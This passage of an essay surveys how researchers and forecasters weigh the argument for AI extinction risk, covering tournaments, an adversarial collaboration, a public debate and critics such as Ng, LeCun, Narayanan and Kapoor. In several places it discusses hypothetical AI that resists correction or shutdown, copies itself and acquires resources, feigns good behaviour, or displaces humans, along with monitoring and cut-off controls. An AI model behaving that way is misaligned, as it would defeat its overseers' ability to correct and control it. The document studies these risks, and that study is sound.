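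Hinton had been pessimistic about controlling superintelligence for years. *The Doomsday Invention*, Raffi Khatchadourian's 2015 *New Yorker* article about Bostrom, describes a scientific meeting in London where Hinton said he did not expect superintelligence before 2070. Asked whether people could control it, he replied that there was "not a good track record" of less intelligent things controlling more intelligent ones. When Bostrom asked why he did the research, he said the prospect of discovery was "too sweet". He had therefore accepted much of the argument at least seven years before his warning, so he is a poor example of an expert who had not examined the risk.

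### People who studied the case and found it weaker

Some people have moved the other way, or studied the arguments closely and found them weaker than their proponents do. Ben Garfinkel criticised the classic arguments in a 2020 interview on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice. He objected that they depend on vague concepts, such as "optimisation power", and often on the assumption that a single system suddenly becomes far more capable than all others. He also doubted that human preferences are hard to teach to machines just because they are hard to write down. Nobody can write exact rules for flying a helicopter or recognising a face, but engineers had trained machines to do both.

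Garfinkel still thought that AI safety deserved much more work. He also observed that very few sceptical experts had explained, point by point, where the arguments went wrong. His testimony is unusually valuable because he had no wish to defend the arguments. It also shows that the sceptics could have failed to examine the case even if it was weaker than its proponents believed.

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace questioned each step of the argument. A very capable system might pursue goals only loosely, as people do, rather than plan everything around them. Its values might also differ from human values without causing disaster. For example, image generators learn what faces look like from examples and make small mistakes, but they don't usually leave out the nose. She also noted that the argument seems to apply to corporations, which are more capable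 than any one person and pursue goals that differ from humanity's, but have not destroyed everyone. A proponent could reply that corporations consist of people and need them. Grace did not conclude from the gaps she found that AI was safe, and two months later she published an essay urging people to consider slowing it down.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, who both worked on understanding and aligning AI systems, went further in *AI is easy to control* (2023) and put the chance of an AI takeover at about 1%. They compared training a neural network with bringing up a child. Parents can't see or alter a child's brain directly, but developers can read and change every number inside a network, and training adjusts all of those numbers towards the behaviour they want. They argued that a system that secretly planned to harm people would waste effort on the plan, so training should remove the plan.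 This argument has some force against the claim that goals are hard to instil, but developers can read the numbers without understanding them, and a plan that doesn't worsen performance during training might survive.

### How far to trust a memory

Only researchers themselves can say whether they once put off reading a book about the risk or changed the subject when a student raised it. But people remember their old opinions badly. Gregory Markus, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, compared the answers Americans gave about political issues in 1973 with how they remembered those answers in 1982. Their memories were generally closer to their 1982 opinions than to their 1973 answers. A researcher who is worried now might therefore remember having always been rather uneasy.

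The opposite mistake happens when people believe they have improved. Michael Conway and Michael Ross (1984) studied students who took a study skills course that did little for their grades. Afterwards the students remembered their original skills as worse than they had rated them at the time, which made the course seem to have worked. Someone who feels they have finally understood AI risk might similarly remember knowing less about it than they did.

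Statements from the time can correct both mistakes. Hinton's memory of his forecast agrees with what he said in 2015, while Bengio's account of not wanting to think about the subject leaves out how well he could explain it in 2019. Gates's transcripts record what people knew before they had any reason to revise it. Even so, Gates said in June 2022 that researchers had agreed much less with the argument about shutdown than with the one about alignment, but in the final count about 60% agreed with the shutdown argument and 58% with the alignment argument.

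Researchers who changed their minds are also unrepresentative of the field. Newspapers cover famous scientists who come to fear their own inventions, but not unknown engineers who read the same arguments and remain unconcerned. The median researcher's probability of an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5% between AI Impacts' 2022 and 2023 surveys, while Bengio and Hinton were changing their minds in public.

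### Did the field assume that all would go well?

Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, offered an explanation of the field's calm in *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk disagreements in ML* (2023). He thought that few researchers had confident reasons to expect AI to be safe, and that most acted on an unspoken sense that "the default is everything going well" and would change course only after overwhelming evidence. He noted that nearly half of respondents to the 2022 survey gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of at least 10%, and that machine-learning researchers' public conversation seemed wildly out of step with such figures.

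Part of Bensinger's explanation was that people confuse cautious forecasts with cautious decisions. He took an example from Yudkowsky, in which a company planning a toll bridge assumes half the expected traffic when it estimates revenue, while its engineers assume ten times the expected traffic, mostly heavy trucks, when they design for safety. A researcher who predicts modest effects from AI because that sounds sober is using the kind of caution suited to estimating revenue where the kind suited to safety is appropriate. Bensinger also thought that people wait for others to show alarm, and that they think about extinction in the abstract way they think about myths.

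Gates's interviews support him up to a point. Researchers who expect engineers to solve alignment in the normal course of development, or expect tests to catch the problems, are assuming that AI will resemble earlier technology. That is a default assumption but not a foolish one, because engineers have made most technologies safer by trial and error. It would fail if a system could resist correction, and few of the researchers had met that part of the argument before.

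But researchers had other reasons for doing nothing. Most of those Gates spoke to did not want to change fields, and many who were interested in alignment wanted a specific problem close to their existing work. Others wanted to see examples of the danger in current systems, a standard of evidence that a scientist can defend without assuming that all will go well. One commenter on Bensinger's post doubted the survey figures, suggesting that people who write 10% may only be able to tell a few levels of probability apart and simply mean less than half. If so, their behaviour was less at odds with their beliefs than the figures imply.

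Behaviour may also be a poor guide to opinion. In interviews, 13 researchers told Gates that they might be interested in working on AI alignment. When Gates wrote to interviewees months later, none of those 13 reported doing anything new at work as a result of the interview. The 12 researchers who did report something new had either said no to working on alignment or not answered the question.

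## What happens when experts are shown the arguments

In Pablo Stafforini's bet, a contrarian and a sceptic hire an expert to read the contrarian's case, and whoever wrongly predicts whether the expert will change their mind pays the fee. This is the simplest way to find out whether the expert had already taken the argument into account. If the fee is $1,000, and the contrarian sees an 80% chance that the expert will change their mind while the sceptic sees 10%, the contrarian expects to pay $200 and the sceptic $100, although one of them will pay the full $1,000. A contrarian who claims that the argument would convince any honest expert, but won't risk the fee, probably doesn't believe the claim.

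A good argument should change the views of people who hadn't considered the question and leave considered views unchanged, but the change may not show in the average. Suppose 100 researchers who never looked into AI catastrophe read the case for it. Thirty find it stronger than they had assumed, thirty find it weaker, and forty find what they expected. The group's average may stay the same even though 60 people changed their views. This could easily happen among sensible people, since anyone who expects a text to make them more worried already has a reason to be more worried. The number of people who changed their views is therefore more informative than the change in the average.

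### Five minutes of reading

Field put a small version of the test inside his survey. Respondents rated nine statements on a five-point scale, read one of four short passages chosen at random, and rated the same statements again. Some read an excerpt from Russell's *Of myths and moonshine*. Others read part of *Situational Awareness*, a vivid account of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, or part of *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, the computer scientist Bill Joy's warning, which is mainly about other technologies. The rest read a *WIRED* article about blocking malicious uses of AI. It mentioned neither general AI nor extinction and served as the baseline.

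Of the 111 participants, 87 continued past the reading. Afterwards, they agreed slightly less that people overstate catastrophic risks, and slightly more that technical researchers should be concerned about them. Neither change was statistically significant, and the four passages had similar effects, though readers found Russell's passage the most convincing. Field took the lack of significant change as a sign that researchers have robust and coherent worldviews, and suggested that people may be defensive about their beliefs.

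But his experiment could only have detected a very large effect. About 22 people read each passage. If a person's rating typically varies by 0.8 points between one answer and the next, which is a guess, comparing two groups of that size will reliably detect only a difference of about 0.7 points or more. Before the reading, the academics and the safety researchers in the sample were 1.7 points apart on whether people overstate the risks. So a few minutes of reading Russell would have had to move the average academic two-fifths of the way to the safety researchers' opinion for the experiment to reliably detect the change.

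Field's participants also had little exposure to the arguments. According to Field's consent form, the reading would take less than five minutes, and only about half of the 87 participants read anything arguing that advanced AI could be dangerous. Agreement with one of the statements could not rise much, because 77% had already agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. People also tend to repeat an answer they have just given. Gates's interviews gave researchers much more exposure to the arguments, with the chance to raise objections and hear replies.

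Field also asked what readers found implausible, and some of the replies he published do address a premise. One reader complained that the passage extrapolated "naively from a graph", and pointed out that the same reasoning, applied to computer chips, would eventually predict transistors smaller than physics allows. Another compared it to Ray Kurzweil's habit of predicting human-level intelligence from the number of transistors on a chip. Both were evidently answering a forecast of rapid progress. Their objections concerned how soon powerful AI would arrive, and someone who accepted them could still think it would be dangerous.

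### A tournament in persuasion

The Forecasting Research Institute gave people much longer to consider the arguments. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the source of the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction by AI, ran from June to October 2022 with 169 superforecasters and specialists. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the procedure. Participants first submitted their own forecasts, then discussed the questions in separate groups of superforecasters and specialists. The organisers then merged each group of superforecasters with a group of specialists, and the merged groups debated again and revised their forecasts. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the incentives rewarded both accuracy and written reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate, so participants had a motive to persuade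 each other.

The groups disagreed widely about AI at the end of the tournament. A catastrophe was defined as an event that killed more than a tenth of humanity within five years.

| Median forecast for AI by 2100 | Catastrophe | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 12% | 3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% |

After months of discussion, the experts' median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI was still about eight times the superforecasters'. The experts also gave higher figures for nuclear war and engineered diseases, but the difference was largest for AI. The two groups often agreed about nearer events, but they disagreed about when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The median superforecaster expected this in 2035 and the median expert in 2030. AI systems reached that standard in 2025, so the superforecasters' median was ten years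 too late and the experts' was five.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared forecasts on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. Their accuracy on these questions therefore gives outsiders no clear reason to prefer one group's view of 2100.

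Several people doubted that the tournament had given the arguments a fair hearing. The blogger Scott Alexander thought that many participants had never met the arguments about AI extinction before, and that a couple of months of discussion "in the middle of a dozen other questions" was too little for even a smart person to absorb them. The tournament actually had 59 questions. Peter McCluskey, who took part, had spent so much time among people impressed by AI that he was unprepared to explain to the others why he was impressed too. He also noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. Another participant, Damien Laird, reported that team discussion declined over the months.

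These complaints could explain why the superforecasters didn't change their forecasts, but not why the AI experts, who presumably knew the arguments, had so little influence on them, or why the experts barely moved their own forecasts towards those of people with better forecasting records. McCluskey's remark suggests that some of those who were worried had never had to make their case to an intelligent stranger.

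### Twenty-two people who disagreed

The institute then designed a study to address the criticisms. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published the results in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. They recruited eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of extinction by AI below 1% in the tournament and given good reasons. They also recruited eleven people whom they expected to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, recommended most of this second group.

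The sceptical and concerned groups argued on a private forum for eight weeks in April and May 2023. Every fortnight each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, and each had to summarise the other's view. The sceptics read Karnofsky's essays on why this may be the most important century, and most of them attended question sessions with AI risk experts, including one from DeepMind. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. No other study has given sceptics nearly as much time with the arguments.

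| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Median at the start | Median at the end | Raised their forecast | Lowered it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 5 | 4 |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 0 | 6 |

(The table leaves out a sceptic whose forecast rose only because of a typing error at the start.)

The gap between the medians shrank by about a fifth, almost entirely because the concerned group's median fell. But three of the six who became less worried said the reason was how politicians and the public had reacted to GPT-4, and one gave no reason. Only one reported a change that clearly came from thinking about the argument, after looking again at how often other species had died out since humans arrived. The sceptics' median held steady, although nine of them changed their forecasts, some upward and some downward. None ended above 2%.

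The sceptics understood the case they were rejecting. In a survey at the end, each side listed the best arguments for both positions. The sceptics' list for the other side included instrumental convergence, the difficulty of alignment, the speed of recent progress and the pressure on companies to be careless, which were largely the arguments the concerned group gave for itself. The sceptics had therefore engaged with the arguments, by the definition used for the published critics, and their estimate of 0.12% was a considered one.

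A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* pointed out that the sceptics' list omitted the concerned participants' leading argument, that humanity survives only if many things go right. The sceptics' own leading argument was the reverse, that extinction requires many things to go wrong. If five steps each have an 80% chance, all five happen only about a third of the time, so whichever outcome a person breaks into steps will look unlikely. A concerned participant, whom Rosenberg and colleagues call Yael, evidently saw this, and listed "Extinction looks conjunctive" among the sceptics' best points and "Non-extinction looks conjunctive" among her own side's. The sceptics answered most of the concerned side's case but may have missed the part that challenged their starting assumption.

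Participants also looked for what the study calls cruxes, questions that will be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change people's forecasts for 2100. One of the strongest was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find a model able to copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer should narrow the gap between a typical pair of participants on opposite sides from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Popular debate topics, such as AI's economic effects over the next few years, mattered less.

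Arithmetic limits how far any evidence can be expected to move a sceptic. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate a fairly informative crux with a sceptic whose forecast is 1% and who thinks the crux event has a 20% chance of happening. The forecast would rise to 3.37% if the event happened and fall to 0.41% if it did not. Weighted by their probabilities, these must average to the present forecast: 0.2 × 3.37% + 0.8 × 0.41% = 1%. By the same rule, somebody whose forecast is 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ending up at 1%. So an open-minded person with a very low forecast will look immovable in most experiments, whether or not the forecast was well founded.

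Most of the gap came from what people expected after 2030. Both sides thought it very likely that AI would surpass people in more than 95% of economically relevant work by 2100 (90% for the median sceptic and 88% for the median concerned participant). But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. They also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that threaten humanity, how well society would respond, and how hard it is to kill everyone. On that last point the study's definition helped the sceptics, because it required extinction or a collapse lasting a million years. When asked whether AI would kill more than 60% of humanity, the sceptics' median rose to 1%, and the concerned group's was 32%.

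The sceptics put a 30% chance on AI causing at least one of several very bad outcomes in the next thousand years, such as extinction, the loss of half the population or widespread misery. The concerned group put the chance at 40%. Some sceptics called even a 1% risk high. The sceptics had accepted more of the argument than their headline estimate suggests, and mostly disagreed that such outcomes would happen this century.

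The study is a limited test of machine-learning researchers. Nine of the eleven sceptics were professional forecasters, and each side had only eleven people. Participants had to disagree strongly to join, and the sceptics had already heard the other side's arguments during a tournament without being persuaded, so the selection probably excluded people who change their minds easily.

### An evening at Harvard

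Only one study in this section found that many people changed their views, and it surveyed a public audience. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed people who came to hear Soares talk about his book with Yudkowsky at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising counterarguments he had gathered from colleagues, and the audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. About 180 people attended, and 89 answered the same anonymous questions before and after. They chose among seven ranges for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similar disempowerment if companies continued largely unimpeded.

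| Earlier exposure to the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

(One more person had heard nothing before.) The exposure test predicts this pattern. People who had heard little of the case moved a lot (about one range on the scale, among those who moved), and people who knew it well mostly did not move. Before the event, how much people had heard was not significantly related to how worried they were. Afterwards, those who had heard less were more worried.

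The experts' result is weak evidence. Only two of the ten moved to a different range, both downward, and two random moves would both be downward a quarter of the time. Some of the other eight may have changed their minds within a range, since the middle ranges are 20 points wide. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts were better placed to appreciate the counterarguments, such as the possibility that language models learn human values from human text. The data are consistent with that explanation, but also with two people simply having second thoughts.

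The event's organisers waited until after the event to ask people how much they had known beforehand, though they could easily have asked earlier. People surprised by the talk might well have decided that they had known little before, as Conway and Ross's students did after their course. If so, some of the link between inexperience and changing one's view comes from when the question was asked.

The speaker was an advocate who had helped write the paper, and the audience had chosen to attend an event about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Forty people answered the first survey but not the second, perhaps because they had left unimpressed. Kestin's questions made the evening less one-sided than a lecture, but there was no parallel evening at which a sceptic gave the talk and an advocate asked the questions. Without one, we can't tell whether the newcomers changed their views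 because the argument was good or because a practised speaker had an hour with them. They might have moved just as far the other way after a talk by a sceptic such as Yann LeCun.

The self-described experts also weren't necessarily machine-learning researchers, and only eight of the 89 were faculty or academic researchers of any kind. The experiment supports the idea that the arguments change the views of people unfamiliar with them but not of people who already know them. It can't show which group machine-learning researchers resemble.

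### Considered, or merely settled

Researchers who still dismiss the risk after hearing the case may have considered it long ago, or they may have an outlook that settled their answer in advance and that a few pages won't change. Suppose that among 1,000 researchers who dismiss the risk, 200 have a considered verdict, 500 have a default attitude that a full hearing would change, and 300 have an outlook that no hearing would change. After reading a five-minute text, 190, 400 and 294 of them, respectively, might still dismiss the risk, for a total of 884. A full hearing would change the minds of 400 of those 884, or 45%, compared with 50% of the original group. Field's result is therefore almost no evidence that his respondents had considered the question. A long hearing would identify most of the 500, but it wouldn't distinguish the 200 from the 300.

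The 2024 sceptics heard the arguments at length, so their continued doubt reflects either a considered judgement or an outlook that arguments can't change. One commenter on the institute's summary argued strongly that it was a considered judgement. If smart people with good forecasting records hear an argument and still end up far from the advocates' view, he wrote, the argument is not good enough to overcome the general rule that long, complicated arguments about the future are wrong. He added that the advocates had more at stake, because they are among the most important people in history if they are right, while a superforecaster loses little by moving from 0.1% to 2%.

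This is a good argument, but it depends on the sceptics having judged this particular case. Rosenberg and colleagues report that the sceptics tended to doubt the usefulness of any theoretical argument with several steps. Someone who discounts all such arguments rejects good and bad ones alike, so the rejection is weak evidence. The habit works better on the short-range questions on which the superforecasters earned their records, because a long chain of causes seldom has time to unfold.

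Another commenter thought the difference in reasoning came from the subject, not the people, because predicting a break with the past takes a step-by-step argument, while someone who expects continuity can point to the past. If so, the concerned group would reason much like the sceptics about other questions, but the institute did not test that.

Both sides seem to have had settled outlooks. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned group from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after people arrived. Both starting points are reasonable, but nobody arrived at either during the eight weeks. One of the most informative cruxes for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds by 2030. That might be conformity, though Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that people would take a change of mind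 among colleagues they trust as a sign of important new evidence.

An opinion that comes from a person's outlook can still be a considered one, if the person has met the arguments and can explain why the outlook bears on them. Several of the sceptics could do this. Those who answered the case for AI catastrophe with "Theoretical arguments should not weigh much without real examples" also said that a demonstration of dangerous behaviour would shift their views, so their reply can be tested.

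The 22 participants in the 2024 study changed their views little in eight weeks. This is not a sign of unusual stubbornness, judging by disputes between scholars who have studied a subject for years. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports on researchers who had designed studies jointly with a rival to settle a disagreement. About 34% said that beliefs had shifted, 24% said they had not, and 41% said it was complicated, often because each theory turned out to hold under some conditions. These researchers had new data, which the participants in the 2024 study mostly did not have.

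Replies tailored to a person's reasons can also change opinions that seem fixed. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* recounts earlier experiments in which believers in conspiracy theories discussed their reasons with an AI model, which replied with evidence fitted to those reasons. Their belief fell substantially and stayed lower, although psychologists had widely assumed that facts could not persuade such people. A standard passage, like the ones Field used, can't be tailored in this way, so it may answer objections the reader doesn't have and miss the ones they do. But the calls in the 2024 study were personal, repeated and moderated, and the sceptics still hardly changed their views. So a lack of tailored replies probably doesn't explain why that group, at least, remained unconvinced.

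### An experiment that could tell the difference

An experiment meant to distinguish considered judgments from fixed outlooks should record what people know beforehand, whether the arguments change their views, and what they say would change their minds.

An experimenter would first need to find researchers who differ in how much they have engaged with the arguments. In *Seeking Scientific Consensus*, Buchner, Rose and colleagues (2025) recruited 352 experts to judge a long dispute in economics, mainly from scholars who had cited one of the papers involved. An experimenter studying AI could similarly invite machine-learning researchers who have cited Bostrom, Russell or their critics, and an equal number with similar careers who have not. The invitation should leave out the subject, as Gates's did.

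Before reading anything, each participant would estimate the probability of AI catastrophe, write down the argument for it and the strongest objection, and name evidence that would change their estimate. Participants would then be randomly assigned to spend two paid days studying the case for worry and the best replies to it, the case against worry and the best replies to it, or an unrelated subject. All three groups would have someone available to answer objections. Participants would give a new estimate at the end and another six months later, since people persuaded in conversation sometimes return to their earlier opinions.

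A few months on, some participants would receive the evidence that they had named, if it existed by then. Someone who had asked for an AI model that resists being switched off in a test would get the best such result and the best criticism of it. The different kinds of opinion should then produce different records:

| Opinion before the experiment | States the argument beforehand | After two days with the arguments | After the evidence they asked for |
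|---|---|---|---|
| Considered verdict | Accurately | Hardly moves | Moves |
| Default attitude, good argument | Poorly | Moves | Moves |
| Default attitude, bad argument | Poorly | Hardly moves, but can name the faulty premise | Moves |
| Fixed outlook | Either | Hardly moves | Hardly moves, or asks for something else |

A person might refuse to change their mind because the evidence they asked for turned out to be poor, so outside judges would have to rate its quality without knowing who had asked for it. Participants also differ in how readily they change their minds about anything. *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity* (2025), which tested 6,181 Americans for links between politics and rigid belief, measured rigidity by how little people updated on evidence. Applying the same measure to a surprising result in machine learning would show whether a researcher who won't change their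 mind about AI catastrophe is slow to update on everything.

The experiment is affordable. AI Impacts offered each of its 2023 respondents $50, or roughly $139,000 in total if all 2,778 accepted. The same sum would pay 139 researchers $1,000 each for their two days. A sample that size could detect only a large effect, and detecting a modest one would cost several times as much.

Some of the evidence will come without a new experiment. Participants in the 2024 study recorded how much they would change their forecasts if METR or a similar group found a model that could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The question closes in 2030. If a group finds such a model, the institute can ask the sceptics for new forecasts and compare them with the ones they said they would give.

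## Leading researchers' scepticism since 2023

Most of the sceptics who spent 80 hours studying the case for AI catastrophe were forecasters. The best-known sceptics in machine learning did no such study, but after May 2023 they could hardly avoid the subject, because colleagues they had known for decades had signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*. The statement is a single 22-word sentence and gives no reasons. To learn why Hinton and Bengio had signed it, the sceptics had to ask them or read something longer, and they differ a good deal in how far they went to do so.

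The four questions used to assess the older texts also apply here, from whether the critic names the argument to whether the critic answers earlier replies.

### Ng asks for reasons

On the day the statement appeared, Andrew Ng listed the next pandemic, climate change and an asteroid as real dangers to humanity, and said AI would help with all of them. That was about as dismissive as his old remark about Mars. But soon afterwards he wrote that he did not see how AI could cause extinction, and asked people who did to explain it to him, which few sceptics of his standing have done. He talked to Hinton, Bengio and others. He and Hinton then announced that they agreed that AI scientists should work towards a consensus on the risks, as climate scientists had, and that language models in some sense understand the world.

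Ng wrote in his newsletter that the arguments he heard were frustratingly vague. Some involved a malicious person using AI to make a biological weapon, and others involved AI inadvertently wiping people out, as people have wiped out other species. He thought both amounted to "it could happen", and said he could not disprove them, just as he could not prove that radio signals from Earth won't attract murderous aliens. He added that people already control things more powerful than any individual, such as companies and states.

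Ng's complaint about vagueness applies fairly to many of the people he might have met. Three years later Jacob Coxon, who resigned from the AI company Anthropic with a public warning about extinction, admitted that he needed to get better at explaining how it would happen. Gulf News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* quotes him as saying that specific scenarios are "very difficult to convey". But instrumental convergence goes beyond claiming that something could happen and gives a reason to expect a capable machine to resist correction, which Ng's summary leaves out.

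In an experiment in December 2023, Andrew Ng gave GPT-4 an imaginary command that would start a nuclear war, asked it to reduce carbon emissions, and pointed out that people cause most of them. However he phrased the request, GPT-4 never used the command and instead proposed measures such as a publicity campaign. Ng concluded that a machine clever enough to wipe people out would also be clever enough to know that it shouldn't.

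This does answer a premise, because Russell's imaginary climate machine eliminates humanity by taking its instructions literally, and GPT-4 did not take them literally. The best reply is the one MIRI gave Davis in 2015, that a machine can know what people want without being motivated by it. OpenAI had also trained GPT-4 to refuse this sort of request, and a model that recognises an obvious trap in a short conversation may still go wrong during a long task with no deliberate trap. Ng did not discuss either point.

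In October 2023 Ng told the *Australian Financial Review* that large technology companies were spreading fear of extinction so that governments would pass rules that held back their smaller competitors. Hinton replied that he had left Google so that he could speak freely. Goldman includes experts' interests in his list of evidence for judging them, and some companies may well have had this motive, but it cannot explain Hinton's or Bengio's warnings. Ng himself runs a fund that invests in AI companies.

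### The Munk Debate and LeCun's next machine

On 22 June 2023 a public debate in Toronto considered the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat. Bengio and Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who had organised an open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI training, spoke for the motion. LeCun and Melanie Mitchell spoke against it. Audience support for the motion fell from 67% before the debate to 64% afterwards, so the sceptics won under the rules, which reward the side that gains votes.

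Three points is a small difference, and the motion set no minimum probability for a threat, so somebody who thought the chance was 5% could have voted either way. Mitchell repeated her objection about common sense and argued that talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI already does. The example of the skilled swindler is still the best answer to the objection about common sense.

LeCun argued that the systems of 2023 were far too limited to be dangerous, and that better ones would have a different design, which he had described in a 2022 paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. Such a machine would predict the results of its possible actions and choose those that best satisfied its built-in objectives, including guardrails it could not override. Engineers would improve the guardrails over time, as they had made jet engines reliable.

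Such a machine is more like Russell's coffee robot than a language model is, and Russell's objection applies to it because the designers would have to foresee every harmful route to the goal. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, made this criticism in detail in May 2023. He pointed out that LeCun wanted to build in something like empathy, and that nobody knows how to write empathy down as an objective. LeCun does not appear to have answered him.

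Since then he has mostly said that the danger is remote. In 2024 he wrote that somebody should have a hint of a design for a machine smarter than a house cat before worrying about machines much smarter than people. That October he told *The Wall Street Journal* that talk of AI threatening humanity was "complete B.S." At the end of 2025 he left Meta, Facebook's parent company, to start a company that builds systems of the kind he had described, so by 2026 he had committed his career to the belief that language models are the wrong approach.

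Many researchers share that belief. In a survey for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, which accompanied a report by 24 senior researchers led by Francesca Rossi, 76% thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce human-level general AI. The Decoder reports that 475 people took part, two-thirds of them academics. But a researcher can agree with LeCun about language models and still fear whatever replaces them. Whether the replacement would be dangerous depends on his other claim, that engineers will know how to make it obedient. His reasons for that claim have changed little since 2019.

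### Narayanan and Kapoor

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, have made the most thorough sceptical case since 2023. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) argues that there is no reliable way to estimate the risk, without claiming that the risk is small. Insurers can estimate the chance of a car crash from past crashes, but there are no past extinctions caused by AI to count. Astronomers can calculate the chance of an asteroid strike from physics as well as from craters, but there is no comparable theory of AI. That leaves personal judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor regard the resulting estimates as feelings expressed as numbers.

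Some people have good records as forecasters, but Narayanan and Kapoor argued that these records are weak evidence of how well they judge rare events, because the scoring barely penalises people who exaggerate the chance of such events. The arithmetic supports this. A common score squares the gap between the forecast and the result, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who says *f* when the true chance is *p* can expect an extra penalty of (*f* − *p*)². Forecasting 1% when the true chance is one in 10,000 adds about 0.0001, while forecasting 70% when the true chance is 60% adds 0.01. So a forecaster could exaggerate a hundred rare dangers a hundredfold and expect no more extra penalty than someone who made one ordinary misjudgement.

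This objection applies to the superforecasters' 0.38% as much as to Hinton's estimates. It still held in 2026, since there was no record of AI extinctions on which to base an estimate. The best answer is that governments have to act on some estimate. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which defends the surveys of AI researchers, argues that every policy already relies on a guess, whether or not anyone writes it down. Narayanan and Kapoor would partly accept this, and they recommended policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates.

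In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024), Bengio answered a related objection from critics who compare the worry to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite reward makes it rational to bet on God however unlikely he is. Bengio replied that the comparison works only if the chance of catastrophe is tiny, and nobody has shown that it is. He similarly asked people who think human-level AI is centuries away, or that companies will make it safe in their own interest, how they can be sure enough to stake everyone's life on it. His argument is strong against critics who confidently dismiss the risk, but weaker against those who are unsure about it and doubt that drastic rules would help.

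Narayanan and Kapoor published the 2024 essay in their newsletter, *AI Snake Oil*. In 2026 the blog Planned Obsolescence published a reply by someone who disagrees with them about the danger but sympathises with their standards. The reply compares science to a court, which throws out rumours even when they are informative. Such strict standards make science slow. Svante Arrhenius estimated the warming effect of carbon dioxide in 1896, some eighty years before anything like a consensus on global warming. The blogger would still keep the strict standards, expecting looser ones to bring vaccine bans sooner than good AI laws, but fears that AI is changing too fast for them.

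*AI as Normal Technology* (2025) disputes the premises of the catastrophe argument. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between the invention of a method, the development of products and their adoption, and say that adoption takes decades where mistakes can do serious harm. Factory owners needed about forty years to profit from electric motors, because they had to redesign their factories around them. The two argue that people would therefore have time to restrict what AI systems can do through measures that don't require the system to have good goals, such as auditing and monitoring it, limiting its access and installing automatic cut-offs.

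Narayanan and Kapoor answer Bostrom's paperclip maximiser by arguing that nobody would hand a factory or a power grid to a machine that had not proved reliable at smaller jobs. A machine that followed instructions literally enough to kill people would, they argue, fail long before it was given such control. Bostrom also warns that a weak machine might only be pretending to behave well. Narayanan and Kapoor treat deception as an engineering problem that researchers can work on by improving how they detect it.

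The AI Futures Project, which had just published the scenario *AI 2027*, replied that people were already adopting AI much faster than they had adopted electricity. It added that a company could avoid the delay by using AI to speed up its own AI research, which need not wait for hospitals or regulators. In November 2025 the two sides, including Daniel Kokotajlo of AI Futures, published a list of their shared views. Both held that alignment is unsolved, that AI should not control critical systems for now, and that a secret intelligence explosion inside one company would be bad. They also agreed that very powerful AI would not be a normal technology if it arrived and spread in the next few years. The sceptics' position therefore depends largely on such AI not arriving that soon.

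### How a verdict goes out of date

An expert's reasons can be sound at first and later fail without the expert noticing. In a podcast interview in January 2022, LeCun argued that a program trained only on text, even one far more powerful than GPT-3, could never learn what happens to an object on a table when somebody pushes the table, because nobody bothers to write such things down. By the spring of 2023, ChatGPT could say what would happen to the object. That did not refute LeCun's wider view of language models, which he also supports with other arguments, but anyone who had adopted the view because of this example needed another reason to hold it.

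Evidence about current systems can become outdated within a year. METR ran a randomised trial in which AI tools from early 2025 seemed to make experienced programmers a little slower. Planned Obsolescence recounts that the design failed when researchers tried to test tools from late 2025, because programmers left the study or changed what they worked on rather than risk doing their normal work without AI. A sceptic who cited the first trial in 2026 would have been relying on an accurate result about tools that people no longer used. Ng's experiment with GPT-4 has the same weakness, but Narayanan and Kapoor's point about missing records does not depend on what any particular model can do.

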